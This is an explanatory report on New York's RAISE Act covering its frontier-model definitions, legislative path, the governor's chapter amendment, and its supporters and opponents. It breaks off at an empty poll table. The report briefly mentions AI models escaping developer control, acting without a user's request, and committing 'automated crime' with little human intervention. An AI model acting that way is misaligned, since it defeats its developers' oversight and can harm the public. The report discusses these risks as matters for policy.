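# The campaign for New York's RAISE Act: sponsors, supporters, opponents and the governor's amendments

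## What is the RAISE Act, and how does a bill become law in New York?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law regulating companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The Legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the Legislature rewrite it. The version passed in June (the June bill) therefore differs a good deal from the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (the final law).

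The final law places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as companies that have trained a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a safety plan that describes in detail how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Frontier developers below the revenue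 threshold have lighter duties, and people and businesses that only use AI have none.

### What counts as a frontier model

Developers train an AI model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. The final law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor that performed a million billion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them running together would need just under four months.

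Lawmakers would presumably rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably list a model's abilities before it exists. A developer does know roughly how much computing it is about to buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, citing its link to scores on standard tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, treats a compute threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. It also traces the 10^26 figure to President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

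The proxy has known faults. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is a very imperfect guide to risk, good for deciding which models deserve a closer look and bad for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. New York uses it in the modest way. Crossing 10^26 brings a company under the law, and nothing in either version made the count of operations itself a reason to keep a model off the market. (The June bill did prohibit the release of some models, but the test there was an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".)

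A newer difficulty is that developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, for example by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that uses this extra computing. The thresholds it surveys do not account for this hundredfold difference, and neither does New York's. The final law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. This is already broader than some specialists advised. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the large initial run, partly to avoid measuring again after each adjustment.

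The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also counted smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a small model on a large one's output to give it similar abilities, if the computing for the small model cost more than $5 million. The final law has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause.

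### Two California bills

The RAISE Act had a precedent in California. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes as the first American bill, state or national, aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and obliged cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI. The shutdown rule alarmed people who release models openly, since they can't easily switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Critics also disliked the fixed compute threshold, which they expected to go out of date. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the AI scientists Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and several Democratic members of Congress,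 including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. The bill passed both chambers comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then convened the expert group that wrote the California report, and Wiener tried again with a milder bill. In July 2025 he amended SB 53, which was already before the legislature, to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and to protect employees who raised concerns. It did not include the liability provisions of his earlier bill. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do voluntarily.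 Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The RAISE Act, which New York's Legislature had passed in June, was still awaiting Hochul's decision. Bores and Gounardes issued a statement the same day urging New York to act as well (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025).

### From two bills to one

A bill can go to New York's governor only after both chambers of the Legislature, the Assembly and the Senate, have passed the same text. Sponsors usually start by introducing the same bill in each chamber. Bores introduced A6453 in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced S6953 in the Senate on March 27. Each bill then went to committee, where most of the rewriting happens.

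The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that a bill's number gets a new letter each time a sponsor amends it, so the first amended printing is the A print and the next is the B print. The RAISE Act's prints differ in substance, and people who argue about the act are sometimes arguing about different prints. Open States' *S 6953*, a public log of the bill's progress, dates the Senate's A print to June 3 and its B print to June 9. A bill must normally be on the calendar for three session days before a vote, so that members have a chance to read it.

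The Senate passed S6953-B on June 12. The same day, the Assembly set aside its own identical bill and passed the Senate's instead. Lawyers call this substitution, and it is why official records list the RAISE Act under the Senate number.

### The governor's turn

The Legislature took 180 days to send the RAISE Act to the governor, a step that takes days or weeks in most states. New York's constitution requires the Legislature to present each bill to the governor but sets no deadline, and with 839 bills passed in 2023 and 1,007 the year before, the two branches have settled on an informal system. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, says the governor's office "calls up" bills in batches when it is ready for them. The Senate's rules set a 45-day limit for bills that passed there first, but sponsors can ask for a hold and typically do. Meanwhile, the governor's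 staff consult supporters and opponents. The easy bills go first and the contentious ones last, some of them on New Year's Eve, when few reporters are paying attention.

The governor has ten days after receiving a bill, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections, under the constitutional provision that the New York State Senate publishes as *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*. Two-thirds of the members of each chamber can override a veto. The Senate delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on Tuesday, December 9, 2025, which gave her until Saturday, December 20.

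If the governor takes no action on a bill, the outcome depends on when it was delivered to her. For most of the year, the bill becomes law without her signature. If it reaches her on or after December 22, she has thirty days to act, and if she doesn't, the bill fails without a veto message or explanation, which is called a pocket veto. The RAISE Act was delivered on December 9, so on Reinvent Albany's reading of the practice, it would have become law if Hochul had done nothing, though some accounts say it would have failed by pocket veto if she had let the year run out. Reinvent Albany could find no recent case of a governor letting a bill become law this way. It also suspects that the pocket vetoes of recent decades were unconstitutional, since they require a final adjournment and the Legislature has not had one since the 1970s. The pocket veto still mattered to the bargaining because the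 governor decides when to call up a bill, and by waiting two more weeks, Hochul could have ensured that the bill would fail if she took no action.

### Chapter amendments and the second round of lobbying

Hochul could also sign the bill after agreeing with the Legislature on a chapter amendment, a later bill that changes the one she signed. The name comes from the chapter number a bill receives in that year's laws when the governor signs it. The Legislature usually passes the amendment between January and March, in the new session. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) calls Hochul "a big fan" of them. Some amendments correct a wrong cross-reference, and others change a figure. In 2022, for example, Hochul agreed to restore the state comptroller's power to review contracts before they were signed if the threshold rose from $85,000 to $125,000.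 In the most extreme cases, an amendment can undo what the Legislature meant to do.

The RAISE Act's amendment, S8828, repeals the whole article of law that the June bill created and replaces it with a new one, though the sponsors kept several of their provisions in the new text. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows the amendment passing the Senate on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signing it on March 27. Until then the original act was still law, and it was set to take effect on the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it, which by a simple count of days was March 19. The June text, including its release ban, therefore seems to have been in force on paper for about a week.

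Neither side is obliged to keep such a bargain. Reinvent Albany describes it as a handshake agreement, although the group knows of no chapter amendment that has been blocked or vetoed. The governor also needs the Assembly and the Senate to agree to any amendment, and the original sponsors normally take part in the talks and introduce it. This gave Bores and Gounardes some bargaining power, but a real chance of a veto limited it. According to the New York politics magazine City & State (2025), Hochul had vetoed 140 of that year's bills and signed 713 by December 22, or roughly one veto for every five signatures.

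This procedure gives anyone who lost in June a second, easier chance to change the bill. To stop a bill in the Legislature, opponents need enough members willing to vote against it in public. After passage, the governor's view matters more than any legislator's, negotiations are private, and the exact wording normally becomes public only when the amendment is introduced as a bill. Opponents can also ask for a higher threshold or a smaller fine instead of trying to defeat the whole bill. The governor has a reason to listen, because weakening a popular bill attracts less attention than vetoing it. Supporters can lobby her too, but they are now defending a bill that has already passed.

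Both sides understood this well before December. In November, Bores told Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that the governor could do more than sign or veto the bill, and that he expected formal talks on amendments soon. Venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against the bill at the time. The long wait also brought California's SB 53 into the negotiation, though it was not law, or even close to its final form, when New York's legislators voted. In July, Phillips-Robins and Singer had pointed out that Hochul had until the end of the year, long enough for events in California to influence her decision. In December, Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported, citing two people who had read Hochul's proposed changes, that they would replace the text of the June bill with SB 53 almost word for word.

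### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bores sends a first draft to the major AI developers for comment |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 (March 5) and Gounardes introduces S6953 (March 27) |
| June 12, 2025 | Both chambers pass S6953-B, the June bill |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 9, 2025 | The Senate delivers the June bill to Hochul |
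| December 11, 2025 | Axios reports on the governor's draft, following Transformer |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the June bill after agreeing on changes with the Legislature |
| January 2026 | Legislators introduce the chapter amendment as A9449 and S8828 |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs S8828, which becomes chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 |
| January 1, 2027 | The final law takes effect |

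## How did the sponsors write the bill and get it through the Legislature?

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before running for office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from about a month before the vote, he says he joined the data-analysis company Palantir as a data scientist and rose over almost five years to lead a large part of its government business. He then worked at startups. One of them used AI models to help banks fight money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article in an AI policy newsletter. During those years he also earned a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning. He won an open Assembly seat on the East Side of Manhattan in 2022, and he told Tech Brew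 that he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree elected at any level in New York.

Bores said on the podcast that AI probably wouldn't rank near the top in a poll of his district, where people worry about the cost of living, public safety and schools. But once he mentioned his background, many said they were terrified of AI. Most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He chose to focus on long-term risks partly because few other legislators were working on them.

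Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, had already won passage of measures to protect children online over the objections of social media companies. He told Transformer that the lobbying against the RAISE Act was the most intense he had seen since the fight over those measures.

### Why Bores wanted a law

In 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because the companies had failed to live up to the spirit of those commitments. He said they were skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public documents on their risks and test results. He saw this as a potential market failure. A company that is a few months behind its rivals, or needs to raise money, has a strong reason to skip a test, even if it wrote its safety plan sincerely.

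On the podcast he compared the problem to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and denied it, and to oil companies that knew about climate change. He wanted a company to decide what it would count as too dangerous before the commercial pressure arrived, and then to be bound by that decision. In his memo accompanying the bill, he wrote more bluntly that it tries to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all", as quoted in *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

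Bores also argued that the bill would impose little on the companies, since they had "largely already" committed to what it required. This fits a little awkwardly with his complaint that they weren't keeping those commitments. Both can be true if most companies kept most of their promises and the law was there for the exceptions. Bores said roughly this, describing most people in the field as good actors and the bill as a floor.

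### Two rounds of private drafts

Bores started from the public criticism of SB 1047 and says he accepted about 95 percent of it. He sent out a first draft in August 2024, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the RAISE Act can't have begun as a response to the veto. He sent out a second draft in December. Each time, he asked the companies to mark up the text with the changes they wanted.

He told Tech Brew that the first draft went to all of the major developers, and said on the podcast that each round went to five or six labs. Some responded with what he described to Transformer as "very substantive engagement", while others sent nothing. He singled out California venture capital groups that declined to propose edits and later became some of the loudest opponents, spending money to kill the bill.

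He estimated that he incorporated roughly 90 percent of the feedback from industry. He didn't name the labs that replied or list the requests he turned down, so the figure is hard to check. It also counts every comment equally, so he could have accepted many small corrections and rejected the one change that mattered to a company. The record shows that the companies the bill would regulate had two chances to suggest changes to it before the public saw any text.

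Bores had some experience getting tech companies to accept regulation. For an earlier bill limiting employers' claims to inventions that workers make in their own time, he copied a California law exactly. The industry supported it, he said, because an identical rule meant no additional compliance work. He couldn't do the same with the RAISE Act because no state had yet passed a frontier AI law. He told the podcast that he was in a group text with legislators from about six states who were working on such bills, and that once one state had passed a law, the others could discuss matching it.

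### What the draft kept from SB 1047

MIT Technology Review obtained the unpublished draft and reported on it in January 2025. Government Technology republished the story as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores had left out several of the most disputed or expensive parts of California's SB 1047. The draft created no new government body, whereas SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to its definitions and rules. The draft also omitted SB 1047's public computing cluster for AI projects in the public interest and its shutdown requirement. Critics had said the shutdown requirement would harm open-source models, although SB 1047 had an exemption for them.

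The draft kept the safety plans, the independent audits and the protection for whistleblowers. It also kept the size threshold that Newsom had objected to. The version Bores introduced in March 2025, five months after the veto, used the same figures as the final text of SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing. Bores didn't accept Newsom's objection, but he told the podcast that he would happily adopt a better definition if industry and academics could agree on one.

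The article also included early reactions. Edward Ra, a Republican assemblymember who hadn't read the draft, had no general objection to requiring safety plans. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and had opposed California's SB 1047, said it preferred rules for specific applications. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, advised New York legislators to "buckle up and get ready".

### What changed between March and June

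Bores published the bill on March 5, and the sponsors amended it twice before the vote. The first amended version, the A print, appeared in the Assembly on May 16 and in the Senate on June 3. Both chambers printed the second, the B print, on June 9. The table uses MultiState's analysis for the March text and the New York State Senate for the A print. For the B print, it uses the law firm Willkie (2025) and PRIA's *New York S 6953*, a bill tracker's summary.

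| Provision | March text | Senate A print (June 3) | B print (the June bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $10 million, set by severity |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $30 million, set by severity |
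| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest change in the B print was the removal of the audits. The A print had required large developers to hire an outside auditor each year and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor would assess whether the company had complied with the law and list any failures, and the company would publish the report with redactions. The B print also dropped the whistleblower protections. About a month before the vote, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had suggested a softer bill that mainly required companies to publish a plan. Bores replied that the text was already the result of "many, many compromises", and called the audits "really core to the bill" and the whistleblower protections "extremely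 core".

It is not clear why the sponsors gave them up. Gounardes (2025) announced the Senate vote in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, which listed the bill's duties but mentioned neither provision. The timing suggests the sponsors made a concession to get the bill to the floor before the session ended, but that is a guess. They could have made it to legislative leaders, other members or industry.

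Of the two sections, the whistleblower section may have been the smaller loss. It barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported a serious risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Bores had pointed out that New York already protects workers who report illegal conduct, and that the section only extended this protection to reports of catastrophic risks that might be legal. Since the June bill made it illegal to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an employee who reported such a release would arguably have been protected anyway. The penalty for retaliation was also small, at up to $10,000 per employee. This was the usual figure in New York, but Bores conceded that it was nothing compared with these companies' resources.

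Bores had said the bill largely let companies grade their own homework, with an outside auditor and a legal standard of reasonableness as the two checks on them. Nothing replaced the audits, so only the reasonableness standard remained. Enforcing it depends on the attorney general learning of a problem and being willing to go to court over it.

The new fines favored the biggest companies. The fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million matched the old limits of 5 and 15 percent of computing costs for a developer that had spent $200 million. They were higher than the old limits for developers that had spent less, and lower for those that had spent more. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing could have faced fines of $50 million and $150 million under the March text. By June, its maximum fine per violation had fallen by four-fifths. The sponsors had made this change by the time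 of the podcast, where Bores confirmed the $30 million maximum.

Some of the June edits mainly fixed drafting problems. In the A print, any model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model, however little it cost to make. The $5 million figure was only in the definition of a large developer, so a company that met that definition would have had the full set of duties for every cheap distilled model it released. The B print moved the $5 million into the definition of a frontier model, which matched how Bores had been explaining the bill all along. It also added known critical harms to the definition of a safety incident. The A print had covered only certain events that gave evidence of increased risk, so read literally, it might have required a developer to report a near miss but not a critical harm that had actually happened.

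### What the June bill required

The June bill applied to large developers, meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Bores thought the definition covered fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more, in spring 2025. The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and Bores said that offering a model through an app store there would be enough.

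All of the duties concerned "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to happen in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, acting with limited human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Labenz called the second category "automated crime" on the podcast. Bores liked the phrase and said he would start using it, and it appeared in Gounardes's announcement in June.

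Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either could demand a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The plan had to describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Transformer notes that the bill required detail on many points. The developer also had to review the plan every year, record its safety tests and their results, and keep these records and the full plan for as long as it deployed the model and five years afterward.

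The A print required a company's plan to explain how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone would modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model, or that the model would escape its developer's control. Security measures had to take account of "sophisticated actors", which Bores said included foreign governments. The bill defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model as well as public release, with exceptions for training and testing. Bores considered this important because he thought more of the risk was coming from powerful models that companies run internally.

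The bill gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Examples included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Labenz pointed out that AI coding tools already did things their users hadn't asked for. Bores replied that these events counted only if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. He said a developer wouldn't have to report a janitor glimpsing some code on an unlocked screen, but would have to report China stealing the code.

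### The release ban and distilled models

The bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores usually described this as a ban on releasing a model when the company's own tests show a massive risk. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* and Transformer describe it similarly.

The A print's wording is broader than that. It forbids deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk" and doesn't mention the developer's tests or conclusions. As written, a company could break the rule by releasing a model it believed was safe, if a court later found the risk unreasonable. Bores acknowledged that the standard was imprecise and called his own answer "totally unsatisfying". He said the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that a more exact rule would be out of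 date within months. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

Bores said he added the clause on distilled models largely because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of training its model on ChatGPT's output. Without the clause, a company could copy a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one and stay below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Bores acknowledged that the bill still wouldn't have covered the original DeepSeek model, because the OpenAI model it supposedly learned from was below the threshold.

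The bill might also have missed a future DeepSeek, because it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. By Bores's arithmetic, a company would reach that total with one enormous training run or twenty distilled models at $5 million each. The bill would not have applied to a newcomer that made a single excellent copy for $6 million, about what DeepSeek reported spending on one model. The distillation clause was most likely to affect the big American labs, which routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models.

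Only the attorney general could sue over violations. Besides the fines, a court could order a company to stop breaking the law. Labenz suggested that companies this large might be willing to pay $30 million to end a lawsuit. Bores didn't really dispute this. He expected companies to decide for themselves how to handle society-wide risks, and saw the bill as making them write down their plans first.

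### Committees and the last week of the session

The bill gained sponsors over time. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* from March lists Bores and 17 co-sponsors, and Open States' *A 6453* (2025) now lists 48 sponsors in all. In the Senate, Gounardes had 16 co-sponsors, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025).

The bill became somewhat more urgent in May, when Republicans in Congress proposed to block states from regulating AI for ten years. Bores and Gounardes responded on May 12 with a joint statement, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (2025), which offered the RAISE Act as an example of the laws states should be free to pass. More than fifty New York legislators then wrote to the Speaker of the House to oppose the moratorium, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers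 make final push for AI regulations*.

In the Assembly, the bill spent almost three months in the Science and Technology Committee, which sent it to the Codes Committee on May 29. It moved to Ways and Means on June 11 and passed through Rules the next day. In the Senate, the Internet and Technology Committee held the bill from March 27 until June 12, when the Senate took it from the committee without waiting for a report, a step called a discharge, and sent it to the Rules Committee. Rules approved it 20 to 0, and the full Senate voted the same day.

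The Legislature was due to adjourn on June 12. A bill usually has to wait three days between its final printing and a vote, so June 9 was about the last day the sponsors could amend the text and still be sure of a vote. They printed the version without audits or whistleblower protection that day.

### The debate and the votes

In the Assembly, Bores took questions for about ninety minutes, and some members pressed him on the bill's thresholds. Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked about an AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, which would fall short of the 100 casualties in the bill's definition. Bores answered that existing law dealt with liability after a disaster, and that this bill only specified which extreme cases developers should plan for. When Blumencranz called the threshold "a little arbitrary", Bores replied that any number, like a speed limit, involves a choice.

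Others doubted that the danger was real, or that New York should be the one to deal with it. Lester Chang could imagine AI being used for scams and the theft of secrets, "but I don't see deaths". Daniel Norber worried that the bill would frighten the public by suggesting that the state needed protection from biological warfare, and asked whether other states were doing the same. Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal law would be better and whether the bill would hinder AI development in New York. Bores agreed that a federal law would be better. When members raised the cost of compliance, he cited an opponent's memo that put it at one full-time employee. That estimate came from a think tank analyst, not from the developers who would have to do the work, so it was more useful in debate than as evidence of the cost.

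Brian Maher asked whether a company could face penalties for sorting a spreadsheet by surname, since surnames can reveal ethnicity. Bores explained that a spreadsheet wasn't a frontier model and that the bill had no provisions on discrimination.

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, according to PRIA's record, so almost every Republican who voted supported it. The usual figure for the Assembly is 119 to 22, although PRIA lists only the Senate's votes. Members also knew the wording might change after they voted. Bores had been saying since at least May that the version passed in June didn't have to be final, and he had invited critics to keep suggesting changes while the governor considered it.

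## Who campaigned for the bill, and what did they do?

For six months after the Legislature passed the RAISE Act, a loose alliance of AI safety groups, critics of the technology industry, parents, students and a public-sector union urged Governor Hochul to sign it. In December, when a veto looked unlikely and a rewrite very likely, they began to insist that she sign it unchanged.

### The supporters

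Encode AI, an AI safety group, also supported the bill. It began in 2020 as a youth movement called Encode Justice, and it describes its work as advocating for laws, building coalitions and influencing leaders. Encode lists the RAISE Act among its "recent wins", along with an Illinois law that it says it helped pass. Its exact role in New York is hard to establish, because most advocacy of this kind happens in meetings and phone calls.

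The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of the biggest technology companies. In a statement the day after Hochul signed the bill, the group said it had supported the bill throughout the year's session (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). It co-signed a coalition letter in November, and in December it organized a letter from parents with ParentsTogether, a national parents' group. It also sent reporters the favorable press coverage that followed. Accountable Tech, a group with similar aims, also backed the bill and said youth activists from across the country did too.

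In October 2025, Transformer reported that the bill had broad support from labor groups, startups, investors and prominent AI experts, but it named only one supporter, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and had already supported California's SB 1047. The sponsors cited scientists like him in general terms, telling the public that "the literal godfathers of AI" had warned of the danger.

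At least one prominent labor leader, Wayne Spence, supported the bill. He has led the Public Employees Federation, a union of professional and technical staff in state government, since 2015. Bores and Spence (2025) argued in a Buffalo News op-ed, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, that keeping the public safe is the basic job of any public employee. They compared the bill to building codes, which don't stop anyone from building, and to inspections for asbestos and lead. The state AFL-CIO, New York's main union federation, posted the op-ed on its website.

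The claim about startups and investors is harder to assess without names. Some investors may well have supported the bill, but they were not united behind it. On May 29, two weeks before the vote, a group of New York venture capitalists wrote to the leaders of both chambers to raise concerns about the bill and its effect on innovation in the state. The political news site Empire Report published their letter as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025).

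Dance/NYC, a service organization for the city's dance workers, looks the most out of place among the bill's supporters. It joined in November because its members fear that AI will copy their work and replace them, though the bill addressed neither problem. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) presented the bill as groundwork for stronger protections for cultural workers. It also told members that the bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The sponsors had cut both provisions in June, so some of the people writing to Hochul were asking her to sign an outdated version of the bill.

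### From passage to the coalition letter

The first public statements came out as the bill passed. Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, and if not, why they would let the child use powerful AI without basic safeguards. In the same announcement, he said the bill covered only the largest companies and the most severe risks. Nicole Gill, the executive director of Accountable Tech, urged Hochul to sign the bill immediately and said it held AI companies to standards common in other industries (Accountable Tech, 2025).

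Over the summer, Gounardes and Bores kept the bill in the news by tying it to recent events in AI, often quoting the AI companies themselves. The June announcement had cited OpenAI's judgment that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. On July 31 the sponsors responded to remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that he had been trying to "flash the warning lights". *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025) presented these remarks as a reason to pass the RAISE Act. Altman was an effective person to quote because he could hardly be accused of hostility to the industry.

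Three weeks later, the sponsors pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* (2025), they recalled often being told that leading developers couldn't follow rules like theirs, or that such rules were bad for business. They said the signatures showed that this "was always a lie".

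This is a good answer to the claim that the duties were impossible. If a company can document its safety measures for EU regulators, it can presumably do the same for New York. The argument is weaker against the claim that the bill was bad for business. The sponsors stressed that the companies had signed the code voluntarily, but signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose duties are binding. Companies that want to sell in Europe therefore have a strong reason to sign, and could do so while still not wanting a second set of rules in New York. Opponents could also have asked why New York needed to repeat what Europe had done.

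The biggest outside event was California's adoption of SB 53 on September 29. The sponsors' statement that day, the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), called safeguards on advanced AI "both necessary and possible" and said the two states together could create a de facto national standard. Gounardes and Bores stressed the similarity between the two measures, saying that the RAISE Act, "like California's new law", ensured that the most advanced developers had a plan for avoiding harm. This argument probably helped against a veto, but it was less useful once Hochul proposed to sign California's text instead, because supporters then had to explain why the differences mattered.

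In November the campaign turned to Hochul. Supporters set up a website with a ready-made message to the governor, and Dance/NYC directed its members to it on November 13. These form letters thanked Hochul for her leadership, described the bill as a focused measure covering the very largest developers, and asked her to sign it. The Bores and Spence op-ed, published on November 14, made the same request.

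On November 17, a coalition wrote to Hochul that young people had suffered for more than a decade because nobody had set basic rules for social media at the start. The signers argued that the RAISE Act could keep this from happening again with AI, and that New York could set a new national standard. The Tech Oversight Project, which says it signed the letter, quoted this passage in its December statement but did not list the other signers there. It is therefore unclear how large the coalition was, or whether it included groups other than the usual technology critics.

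### The last two weeks

The Senate delivered the bill to Hochul on December 9, which gave her ten days to act on it. Around the same day, a New Yorker posted a long appeal on an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The writer had spent about twenty hours on research and explained how to phone the governor's office, giving its opening hours and a sample script. Callers could leave a recorded message or speak to an agent. Those following the script would say where in the state they lived and name a provision of the June bill that went beyond SB 53.

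That last detail was shrewd. Hochul seemed likely to sign the bill in some form, so another call for her signature added little. The risk was that she would cut it back to the level of California's SB 53, and the form letters didn't address that because they mentioned no provision that SB 53 lacked. The writer said it was impossible to know whether a handful of calls would matter, but a call took only a few minutes. The privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project had also urged people to contact Hochul, and the campaign group Eko had bought a full-page advertisement.

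The parents' letter followed on December 12, a day after Axios reported on the governor's draft. The parents asked Hochul to sign the bill "as passed by the New York State Legislature" and wrote that some of them had lost a child because of a chatbot or social media (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). About 160 people signed, from across the state, including Potsdam, Buffalo and Far Rockaway, although more than thirty listed no town. Nearly all gave only a first name and an initial, which is understandable for bereaved families, so an outsider can't tell how many had lost a child or belonged to an organized group.

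The parents based much of their argument on the history of social media. They wrote that companies had known their products were harming young people and had chosen to do nothing while regulation lagged behind. They saw the same pattern in the lobbying against the RAISE Act, and said that a company confident in its products would welcome the chance to prove them safe.

They also described the bill as modest. Like SB 53, they wrote, it relied on transparency rather than prescriptive mandates, and it created no new bureaucracy. The comparison with SB 53 also helped the other side, because if the two measures were so similar, Hochul could reasonably ask what New York would lose by adopting California's. The claim about bureaucracy doesn't hold for the final law, which creates a new state office that supporters now count among its strengths.

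Two days later the Buffalo News ran an op-ed in which Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, writing as students, asked Hochul to hold AI companies to the standards of accountability that students face. The Tech Oversight Project then included the op-ed and The Verge's report on the parents' letter in a press release, *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025). In the headline, the group called on Hochul to sign the law and "not water it down".

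The campaign was now asking for more than Bores expected, since he had long been prepared for amendments. A sponsor can point to outside groups' demands for the full bill when he bargains, but this makes the groups' later reaction hard to interpret. On December 20, five days after warning against a diluted bill, the Tech Oversight Project applauded the law as "a key victory" and didn't mention Hochul's changes.

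### Where the 84 percent came from

Throughout the campaign, supporters cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. The firm Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between May 15 and May 20, 2025. Its head, Matthew Shelter, announced the results on June 9 in an article for Empire Report, three days before the Legislature voted. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, gave an error range of plus or minus 3.5 points and these figures for support among different groups:

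| By party | By race or ethnicity | By region |
|---|---|---|
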